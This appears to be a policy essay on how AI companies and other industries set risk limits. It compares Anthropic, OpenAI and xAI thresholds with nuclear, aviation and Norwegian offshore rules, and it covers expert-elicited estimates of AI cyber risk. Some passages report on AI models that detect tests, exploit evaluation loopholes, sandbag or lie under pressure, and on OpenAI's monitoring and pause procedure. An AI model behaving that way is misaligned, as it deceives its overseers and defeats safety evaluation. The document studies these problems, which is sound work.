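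Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish Risk Reports that at least one independent outside party reviews. It recommends stricter measures for the industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

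Some of these duties also depend on whether a particular model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as crossing the same threshold. But a doubled rate of progress describes a company's research as a whole rather than a single model. Zinner notes that the day before the November filing, Anthropic stated in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That statement and the filing can both be true, but together they make it hard to tell which duties have begun.

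OpenAI uses a much larger multiple. A model reaches its "Critical" level for self-improvement if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and this pace lasts for several months. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also count. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which is a stronger response than Anthropic's. But a company could progress at two or three times its usual speed without reaching this level. OpenAI's lower level, "High", covers models that help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and it requires only security controls.

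Both companies explain why rapid acceleration would be dangerous, but neither explains why its threshold should be a factor of two, or five, rather than three. Readers can fairly ask for a reason, because the choice of factor determines how much warning everybody gets.

### Test scores

Someone has to turn a capability threshold into tests before anyone can apply it. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it relies on structured arguments instead. OpenAI's thresholds contain no pass marks either. A critical forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, observes that the framework contains little about evaluations, so readers have to look at the documentation for each model. By then the model is finished, and if a pass mark first appears next to the result, outsiders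 cannot tell whether the company chose it before seeing the score.

xAI did state its pass marks in advance. It called them risk acceptance criteria, a general term for rules about when someone may take a risk. Under the August 2025 version, it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons.

Suppose a model answers 4% of such questions and passes. An attacker can still ask again in different words. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of working, 17 attempts would give an even chance of at least one answer, and 50 would give an 87% chance. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be lower, because some questions may never work, or higher, because a persistent attacker learns from refusals. An answer might be useless, or it might supply the one step the attacker was missing.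 The score doesn't measure the chance of success over repeated attempts, how useful an answer would be, or how many people would try.

xAI's other limit was for dishonesty, and it was very loose. It used MASK, a public test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt puts it under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. A single rate also gives a lie in a sales pitch the same weight as a lie to an engineer who is checking the model's work, although the lie to the engineer matters far more for keeping AI under control.

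These limits still have an advantage over "strong argument", because an outsider who ran MASK on the model could contradict xAI's reported score, much as the patient survey contradicted the English hospitals' figures. But nobody could use the limits to hold xAI to any level of harm. xAI may have changed them since August 2025, so anyone judging the company would need to check the latest version.

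Even an honestly reported score can be a poor measure of a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. OpenAI calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and proposes either testing in a way that overcomes it or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. With an upper estimate, the company would compare the threshold with a judgment about the model instead of its measured score.

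### Procedure

Exact numbers are most common in procedural rules. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures.

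Anyone can check some of these promises by date alone. If seven months pass without a Risk Report, Anthropic has broken its policy, however it interprets the wording. But other deadlines start only when Anthropic makes a judgment. For example, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after it determines that the model could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed publicly.

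Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic reasons that these employees can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Sharing the report gives potential critics the information they need, which a promise of "internal transparency" might not. The policy does not specify which employees receive it, and 200 people who work on unrelated products would be less useful than 20 who understand the tests.

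OpenAI uses a procedural number to tell particular people when to act. In August 2026, it reported that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity by a model. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is good design because the teams are expected to pause when in doubt and know that the decision is theirs. However, outsiders cannot see the alerts or time the response.

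Procedural numbers are useful, but a company can comply with all of them and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic says its yearly check will focus on procedure, "not substantive outcomes". Power warned about this kind of audit, and a clean result is not evidence that the risk is low.

### Words in place of numbers

Where a company sets no numeric limit, the limit depends on an ordinary word such as "significantly". For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". If a model raises the yearly chance of such harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the chance doubles but rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If a model raises it from 10% to 11%, the relative increase is only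 a tenth, but the added risk is 100 times as large. A company could call either increase insignificant by choosing the more convenient comparison. With a numeric limit, it would have had to choose beforehand.

Verbal estimates are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes a severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment (a hidden tendency to pursue the wrong goals) as "very unlikely" in one heading, and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated" in another. The remaining risk is 2% if these phrases mean a 5% chance of the misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the harm, but 0.3% if they mean 1% and 70%. Both readings are natural, so a reader needs to know the intended probabilities before judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

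OpenAI's central phrase is "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about the level of assurance safeguards must provide. This seems right about the level of risk, but the framework does commit OpenAI to having safeguards. If the company released a model at the High level for biological weapons with no protection against misuse, it would plainly violate that commitment. If it released the model with weak protection, critics would have to argue about what is sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision.

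There are decent reasons for using words instead of numbers, besides the difficulty of estimating the risk. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and it wants room to change how it evaluates risks as the science improves. The drawback, which Anthropic concedes, is that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

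A threshold in words can also have consequences. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity has no numeric cut-off, but the company still had to judge whether its model Astra met it and publish that judgment. The level covers, among other things, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might be this capable. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many research jobs paused until they met stricter security rules, though it also cited a recent security incident as a reason for slowing down. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

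In such a case, OpenAI's response matters to anyone who wants to hold it to its policy. The company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it controls when the halt ends. Critics can ask when it finished the standard, what the standard requires, and which work on Astra went ahead in the meantime. In August, some training and evaluation runs already met the new security requirements, while many others remained paused. Critics would find it much harder to show that the standard was too weak, because OpenAI has not stated how much risk may remain after safeguards.

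## Setting the limit: who decides how much risk is acceptable

AI companies have mostly not stated what probability of a catastrophe they consider acceptable, but regulators of nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have published such limits for decades. Someone had to choose and justify each limit. Norway's offshore oil industry is the closest precedent for AI because its companies choose their own limits.

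### How regulators arrived at their numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work on safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It consulted the public, tested a provisional version from 1983 and adopted the goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed one tenth of one percent of their risk of death from all other accidents. The commission applied the same fraction to cancer deaths. If accidents of every kind kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, the first goal allows a risk of about one in two million a year. Koessler and colleagues note that the commission also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor.

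The commission uses these goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements. This divides responsibility fairly clearly. An operator is accountable for breaking a requirement, and the commission is accountable if its requirements are too weak to achieve its goals.

The British limits came from a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. The inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that people could debate them. The Executive did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992. It decided that no member of the public should have to bear more than a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death from a large industrial plant, which was close to the average risk of dying on British roads. It called annual risks below 1 in a million "broadly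 acceptable", since people rarely change their behaviour because of risks that small.

The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight-hour has a more technical origin. The US Federal Aviation Administration put it in an advisory circular in 1988, without an inquiry like Sizewell's. According to European guidance on the equivalent rule, accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could destroy it, and divided by 100 to get the limit for each failure.

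In each case someone can look up the comparison and dispute it. A critic could argue that people choose to drive but don't choose to live near a reactor, or that a modern aircraft has far more than 100 ways to fail. Many other limits have a weaker basis. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few worked out the costs and benefits systematically.

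The results vary widely for accidents that kill many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some of this variation reflects different attitudes to large disasters. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people. It becomes 100 times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, whereas a limit on expected harm would become only ten times stricter. For 1,000 deaths, the Dutch limit is therefore one in a billion.

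It also matters whether a limit covers one danger or several combined. US regulators used to limit three dangers from rocket launches (debris, toxic gas and blast) separately, at 30 in a million each. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total rose only from 90 to 100, but anyone who saw just one of the old limits would have thought the rule three times as strict as it was.

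### When meeting the limit is not enough

Under a pass-or-fail limit, an operator whose risk is just below the line has no further duty to reduce it. British law instead requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). If the risk is above an upper limit, the activity is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below that limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The pressure to find further improvements largely falls away only once the risk is low enough to be broadly acceptable. The consultancy DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017) gives a practical reason for having more than two categories: risks are usually too complex and uncertain to divide into acceptable and unacceptable.

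Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 5 in 100,000 chance of death a year. This is half the upper limit, so the plant would pass a test that checked only the limit. Suppose also that a new safety system would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing half a death on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. A system costing £1.5 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably have to install it anyway, because the cost is not *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. The operator could refuse a system that cost £100 million.

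ALARP therefore requires the operator to explain why it did not reduce the risk further. In the toxin case, a company subject only to a pass-or-fail limit could answer its critics by showing that its estimate was below the limit. Under ALARP, it would also have to explain why it had not, for example, restricted detailed laboratory help to vetted users. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a defendant prosecuted for breaching such a duty to reduce risk has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

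Britain also requires offshore operators to keep a record that makes the duty enforceable. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Britain introduced a "safety case" regime, in which each operator has to make a documented argument that its installation is safe. The Norwegian risk analyst Jan Erik Vinnem (2021) compares the British and Norwegian systems in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* ("Should the Petroleum Safety Authority change its requirements for risk tolerance limits?"). He explains that British operators have to document the safety measures they considered, including those they rejected. An investigator can then ask why the operator rejected a particular measure.

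Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues find ALARP vague and think it can encourage excessive caution and stifle innovation. But in a 2006 study of Norwegian practice, Vinnem found companies using cost-benefit analysis to argue that they need not adopt precautions that were already standard in the industry, which he calls "negative ALARP". The term "grossly disproportionate" leaves a lot to judgment, so the strength of the duty depends on how rigorously a regulator or court examines the operator's reasons.

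### Norway, where companies set their own limits

Norway has required offshore operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria since 1991. Under *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, from the offshore safety regulator Havtil (until recently called the Petroleum Safety Authority), the criteria must cover risk to workers, loss of an installation's main safety functions, pollution and harm to third parties. Havtil's guidance describes the criteria as upper limits. On paper, then, operators in Norway too must always consider reducing the risk further, even if they are within the limits.

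Concern about responsibility was the reason for leaving the choice to companies. Norwegian law makes the operator fully responsible for identifying and controlling hazards. According to Vinnem, people commonly concluded from this that the authorities could not define tolerable risk themselves and could only require companies to do so. If the state chose the limit, an operator might treat safety as the state's responsibility.

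Nearly all the companies limited the average risk for people on production installations to 10 deaths per 100 million hours on board, and most allowed 20 for the most exposed groups. Vinnem found that they had left the limit unchanged for more than 20 years, while the actual risk fell almost tenfold. People spent about 55.5 million hours on these installations in 2020, so the limit would have allowed five or six deaths that year. (Vinnem writes that it corresponds to one death every two years, but that would fit a limit ten times stricter.) There were two fatal accidents on production installations in the 20 years to 2020.

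Such a short record reveals little about rare disasters, but Vinnem also cites an estimate of slightly more than 1 death per 100 million hours, which includes them. By this estimate, the risk could have risen severalfold without any company exceeding its limit. Vinnem concludes that the limit had little or no influence on how companies designed and ran conventional installations. He assumes that companies kept it high so they could try unusual designs that might be less safe for workers.

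Other rules constrained the companies more. The regulator itself specified the loads and accidents that an installation's main safety functions must withstand, and it required free-fall lifeboats and extensive firefighting systems. Operators may not use a risk calculation to avoid these requirements. So Norway's improving record is not evidence that company-set limits work, because it fits at least as well with the limits having hardly mattered.

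Gerhard Ersdal, an official at the regulator, said that many analysts compare their results with the criteria even when everyone can see beforehand that the results will be well within them. In *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, he wrote that companies largely use risk analyses for "trivial" verification, when they could use them to understand the system and compare ways of improving it. He argued that the criteria generally don't stimulate further risk reduction. Vinnem similarly thinks a "good enough" mentality has gradually replaced the legal aim of continuous improvement.

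The Norwegian researchers Aven and Vinnem (2005) wanted to do without preset risk limits. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, they proposed that companies choose safety measures by their cost-effectiveness in a broad sense, which would bring Norway closer to British ALARP. They thought this would achieve more than checking whether a risk was below a preset limit.

In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) used expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weighs each outcome by its probability, to argue that limits chosen by industry would not generally serve society. In an invented example, an accident would cost $10 billion, of which the company would bear only $2 billion. Reducing the accident's yearly probability by one in 1,000 is then worth $10 million a year to society but only $2 million to the company. A company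 that spends $2 million and stops is acting rationally, but a limit chosen on the same reasoning will be too lax. Ersdal agreed that weak criteria are "the right choice from a business perspective". Abrahamsen and Aven concluded that if a country uses such criteria, the authorities should set them, but that it might do better without them.

By 2021 Vinnem no longer supported abandoning limits. He wrote that the earlier proposal had assumed a few large operators willing to pay extra for safety. Since then, many smaller companies had entered the industry, and falling oil prices had made everyone more concerned about costs. Companies had never taken the general duty to reduce risk very seriously, and he saw no reason to expect them to start once the limits were gone. He also thought that without a numeric limit, regulators would find it harder to challenge a company. Even when a regulator disagrees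 with the conclusion of a broad assessment, it is hard to show exactly where the assessment went wrong.

Vinnem preferred that the regulator specify how strict companies' limits must be, either as a figure or by tying them to accident statistics. Operators could also be required to justify their limits in the development plan that the authorities must approve for each new field. He rejected the idea that the industry alone should decide the limits, pointing out that another Norwegian agency had already published limits for hazardous plants.

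The regulator has not settled the argument. It commissioned *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier, En evaluering* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), which considered whether to give the criteria less weight, adjust them or drop them. Proactima's *Risikoakseptkriterier* (2023) then compared four approaches, from a regime built on general principles to one with stricter requirements for the criteria. In its summary, Havtil reports only that all four have advantages and disadvantages. Ersdal warned that companies would probably carry on much as before under any of them.

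Norway let operators choose their own limits, and the result is a discouraging precedent for AI companies, which lack the decades of accident data and the specialist regulator that Norway's operators had. The main problem was that nobody held the operators to account. They were plainly responsible for their limits, but according to Vinnem no one had drawn attention to the growing gap between the limits and the actual risk. Norwegian operators also had a duty to reduce risk, but they did not have to document their efforts as British operators did, and the duty had less support in the courts. Britain's similar duty had more force because somebody could demand to see how a company had met it.

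### The case for stating a limit for AI

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why AI companies should nonetheless define risk thresholds. A limit on deaths or economic damage addresses what the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold may concern an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons can be measured in the same units, so a company can avoid spending heavily on one danger while accepting much more risk from another. A limit also connects risk estimates to decisions, since without one a company could commission a careful estimate and then ignore it. Finally, a limit leaves the company free to choose how to meet it, which is useful when safety methods are changing quickly.

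Their most relevant argument for accountability concerns motivated reasoning. A company that has spent heavily on a finished model has strong incentives to decide that the risk it finds is acceptable. If it has to state the limit before it sees the estimate, it can't adjust its standard to suit the result. This fits the laboratory finding that people who set a minimum target in advance were less likely to keep investing in a failing product. But a limit has this effect only if it is strict enough to constrain the company. The Norwegian companies fixed their limits decades in advance, but the limits were so easy to meet that the companies had no need to reason their way around them.

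SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, goes further and wants companies to begin with a number. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, it argues that any company with a capability threshold has already chosen a tolerance for risk, knowingly or not. It describes a kind of conversation its staff have often had. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because a particular threat could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of this at about 5% and, when pressed, says that 5% is acceptable because it would be hard to get much lower and doing nothing is at least as risky. Part of their disagreement about the safeguards is really about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model could resolve.

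Under SaferAI's proposal, a company would derive its capability thresholds and safeguards from a stated risk threshold and publish the reasoning. SaferAI complains that critics currently have "nothing to pushback against" because companies don't justify their capability thresholds. This seems right, since people would question an executive who wrote that a 5% chance of a million deaths was acceptable.

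Koessler and colleagues take the objections to risk thresholds more seriously than SaferAI does. The main objection, they think, is that risk estimates are unreliable. Companies could exploit this to produce conveniently low figures, so a limit might only move the motivated reasoning from setting the standard to estimating the risk. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has countless uses, and its developers can't foresee or take responsibility for all of them. Koessler and colleagues respond that regulators can restrict a limit to certain harms. They think limits are especially justified where a single event could do enormous damage and no other business between the developer and the harm could be held accountable instead.

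The remaining objection is that choosing a limit requires very difficult value judgments, such as how to weigh scientific progress against deaths, or how cautious to be when little is known. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. Their difficulty is therefore a reason to start discussing them early.

### What carries over from nuclear power and aviation

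At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together people from AI companies, nonprofits and the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD's account, participants doubted that AI could easily adopt the precise probabilities those industries use. Frontier AI systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and their many uses make the risks hard to estimate. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. SaferAI similarly points out that the first risk estimates for reactors were poor, but experts had to publish their methods, and outside criticism helped to improve them.

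Most of these difficulties concern how to check whether a model meets a limit, and they are much weaker reasons for not choosing one. Aviation regulators relied on accident records, and AI has nothing similar. But the US nuclear goals rest on a comparison with the other risks people face, which didn't require a long record of reactor accidents. Someone could similarly decide that AI should not add more than a certain fraction to people's existing risk of death, even if no one could yet show convincingly that a particular model complied.

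Ersdal offered a useful test of when a numeric limit can support a decision. If different teams would reach the same result with whatever methods and data they preferred, knowledge is strong and a numeric limit works well. If they would agree only when told which methods and data to use, knowledge is of medium strength. If they would disagree even then, an analysis can help people understand the risk and compare alternatives, but it cannot verify that the risk is below a limit. Estimates of AI catastrophe probably belong in the last category for now, though some of their components, such as how often a safeguard fails in testing, may belong in a higher one. Vinnem makes a similar point about new offshore designs, which often combine familiar parts. He would handle the remaining uncertainty with cautious assumptions or a larger margin below the limit.

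Borrowing a number from another industry would be risky, because the choice of number largely determines whether a risk counts as acceptable. If the earlier example of a 5% chance of a million deaths applies to a single year, it amounts to 50,000 expected deaths, or a risk of about 6 in a million for each of the world's 8 billion people. This is well within the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for an individual, so a company could describe the risk as tolerable. But the Dutch nuclear limit allows only a one in a billion chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Anyone who adopts a limit from another industry should have to explain why they chose it, since a company using either of these could truthfully say that it follows established safety practice.

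AI companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. When AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues think limits should usually cover marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other available systems or methods already pose. But it is unclear whether the comparison should include competitors' models, or those they are expected to release soon. If it does, each company could be reckless partly because it expects the others to be. Each might truthfully report that it had added very little risk, and no company would have to answer for the total.

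### Whether a limit should inform or determine the decision

Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to let risk thresholds inform their decisions but not determine them. A company would consider the limit along with its capability thresholds, expert judgment, its own legal and reputational risks, and strategic questions such as whether a competitor will soon release a similar model. If it found that a capability threshold allowed more risk than the limit, it might still keep that threshold because the model has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate.

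Under this advice, an executive who releases a dangerous model cannot avoid responsibility by claiming that the rules left no choice, because the number does not determine the decision. But the advice could make it harder to hold the executive accountable. Suppose that in the toxin case the limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal attack, and the company's own estimate before release was 3 in 10,000. Under a strict rule, the release would be a clear violation. If the limit only informs the decision, the company can reply that it considered the estimate, gave it appropriate weight and found the benefits more important. Critics would then have to argue about the weight of every other consideration, and the company may never have written those weights down.

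Whether responsibility stays with the decision-maker depends on what happens when an estimate exceeds the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could veto the release or whose permission could be required. It would then be clear who had accepted the extra risk. They also suggest further tests, perhaps with outside evaluators, which might improve the estimate but would not by themselves make anyone accept responsibility for exceeding the limit.

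British practice treats a risk estimate above the upper limit as nearly decisive, but an operator whose estimate falls below the limit must still justify the risk. This is better for accountability than treating every estimate as merely informative, because a high estimate has a definite consequence and the operator cannot rely on a low one alone. However, a poor estimate could block a safe and useful model. A company could reduce this danger by treating the limit as binding unless a named person or body overrides it and publishes the reasons, which would preserve the company's discretion but make its use visible.

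Experts are divided on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out deploying a system. In late 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements about AI thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the automatic ban averaged exactly 0. Support was much stronger for examining the system further before deployment (1.49). Respondents also favoured a duty to reduce risks between the acceptable and unacceptable levels to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP (0.90).

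### Who should set it

Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ideally set the limits, and that companies should do so until regulators act. They prefer regulators because the public bears most of the harm if a model causes a catastrophe, and regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives to take that harm into account. In the expert survey, the statement that companies alone should set thresholds received the least support of all 98 statements (−1.43). Respondents also rejected having companies set them for now and governments later (−1.03), although this is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. They didn't want governments to act alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

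A panel could bring in people whom a company would ignore, but it could also recreate the problem of many hands. If 30 organisations negotiate a number, each can later say it wanted a different one. The arrangement at Sizewell seems better, because many people contributed to the debate but a single regulator published the limits and had to defend them.

Another reason to involve a public body is that risks add up across companies. If companies together released 50 models a year that each just met a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 200 a year. No single company is in a position to decide how much risk the whole industry may impose, or how to divide it up. Aviation regulators faced a small version of this problem when they divided the total risk they allowed among 100 possible failures, and they could do so because they had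 authority over the whole aircraft.

Regulators would need considerable expertise to set a limit well. SaferAI thinks a numeric tolerance would make their job easier, because they would not have to keep redefining dangerous capabilities as the technology changes. Koessler and colleagues say it would also spare regulators from prescribing particular safeguards, but warn that they would have to examine each company's estimates in detail and perhaps make their own. The necessary knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weak points. A government that sets a limit could reasonably also supply some of the assumptions about attackers and answer for them.

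The British system addresses the Norwegian worry that a state-set limit would relieve companies of responsibility. The regulator is accountable for where the upper limit lies, and the operator has to show both that its risk is below the limit and that it could not reasonably have done more to reduce it. A regulator's limit can also become outdated. One option Ersdal presented was for the authorities to set criteria that become stricter over time, as the English waiting-time limit did. The Norwegian companies could keep their old limits by doing nothing, but under this option a company or regulator would have to argue for keeping one.

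## Estimating the risk: how assumptions decide whether a limit is met

Once there is a limit, someone has to estimate the risk and compare the two. For a danger such as cybercrime, the usual measure is expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. The inputs to this calculation are often assumptions rather than measurements, and a small change in one of them can determine whether a company may release its model.

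### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to shut down hospital networks. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $500 million in damage. Tests suggest that a new model would raise the chance of success to 2%. The company has promised not to add more than $300 million a year in expected harm.

- Without the model: 100 × 1% × $500 million = $500 million
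- With the model: 100 × 2% × $500 million = $1 billion
- Added harm: $500 million, which is over the limit

Now suppose an analyst argues that only 50 of those attempts are serious. The added harm falls to 50 × 1% × $500 million = $250 million, and the company can release the model. The model, the test results and the limit have not changed. Responsibility has moved to whoever chose the number of attempts, although the company probably sees that person as having supplied an input.

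Each attempt adds $5 million of expected harm, so the limit falls at 60 attempts. Anyone who wants the model released can work this out beforehand and look for a defensible argument for a lower estimate. There will usually be one, because victims don't report every attack and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an attempt, such as whether a gang that tries the same hospital five times has made one attempt or five. This is how a company could produce the conveniently low figures that Koessler and colleagues warn about.

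The estimate could also fall within the limit without anyone making a doubtful choice. Suppose three people each lower their own input by 16%, an adjustment each could defend. The estimate becomes 84 attempts × 0.84% × $420 million, or about $296 million, which is just within the limit. None of the three decided to release the model.

The example also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. If easier attacks attract more criminals and attempts rise to 150, expected harm with the model is $1.5 billion and the added harm is $1 billion, twice the original estimate. A company that only tests how much its model helps a given attacker would miss this increase.

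### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Researchers at SaferAI have made the most detailed public attempt to estimate these inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers first choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small businesses with ransomware, and break it into steps. They estimate the risk without AI from past incidents and expert review. Then they estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success, and the damage.

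There is little direct evidence about the effect of AI, so experts infer it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. An expert looks at one task and imagines a model for which it is the hardest task the model can reliably solve. The expert then estimates how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to that model could, for example, write a certain kind of malware. The estimate includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The aim is to repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

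The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then revise them. A computer repeatedly draws values from the revised estimates and calculates the total harm for each draw. Each draw uses one expert's set of estimates rather than an average across experts, so the final range reflects their disagreement.

Nine cybersecurity experts went through two rounds of this for one scenario. Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such cap. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark task became harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable models, which a limit is most likely to affect. In the hospital example, experts would differ most on inputs like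 the analyst's count of attempts.

Murray and colleagues report that applying the method to one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. They therefore also tried simulated experts, language models prompted to answer as, for example, the leader of a team that tests companies' defences. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often considerably lower. Their estimate of total risk was therefore lower too, and the gap widened for more capable models. The simulated experts' estimates also had less uncertainty.

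The choice between human and simulated experts could therefore decide whether a model meets a limit. A board can ask a human expert to defend an estimate, and the expert's reputation can suffer later if the estimate proves wrong. With a simulated expert, the board would have to question the people who selected the language model and wrote the prompts. Those people should be ready to answer for the estimates as their own.

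Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. Some of the known weaknesses would make the estimates too low. The experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average, which can understate the total when a few attacks cause most of the damage. The calculation also doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though more people would probably try if success were likelier. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that attackers adapt to new defences, so cyber models built on past data quickly go out of date.

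The argument for making such estimates anyway is that they help people find out where they disagree. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing visible happens, its makers have to revisit their assumptions. A prediction of "significant" damage, or one of Anthropic's verbal ratings, is much harder to refute. There is also a precedent for relying on judgment when data are scarce. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates for the risks of nuclear plants.

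### A common cyber limit

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) builds on this work and tries to translate the companies' different thresholds into common minimums that outsiders could check. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

The estimate for cyberattacks starts from a global cybercrime cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, divided among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. The next step is to estimate how many extra attacks a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would cause if anyone could use it. For phishing, the assumptions are 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts, and $10,000 of harm per success, which gives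 $19.2 billion of extra harm a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year.

They then adjust the total for how the company releases the model. The table gives their estimates of added yearly harm under three assumptions about the current cost of cybercrime.

| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
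| Anyone can download and modify it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Any customer | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

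Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge. The law's figure is for damage from a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total that comes mostly from many small crimes.

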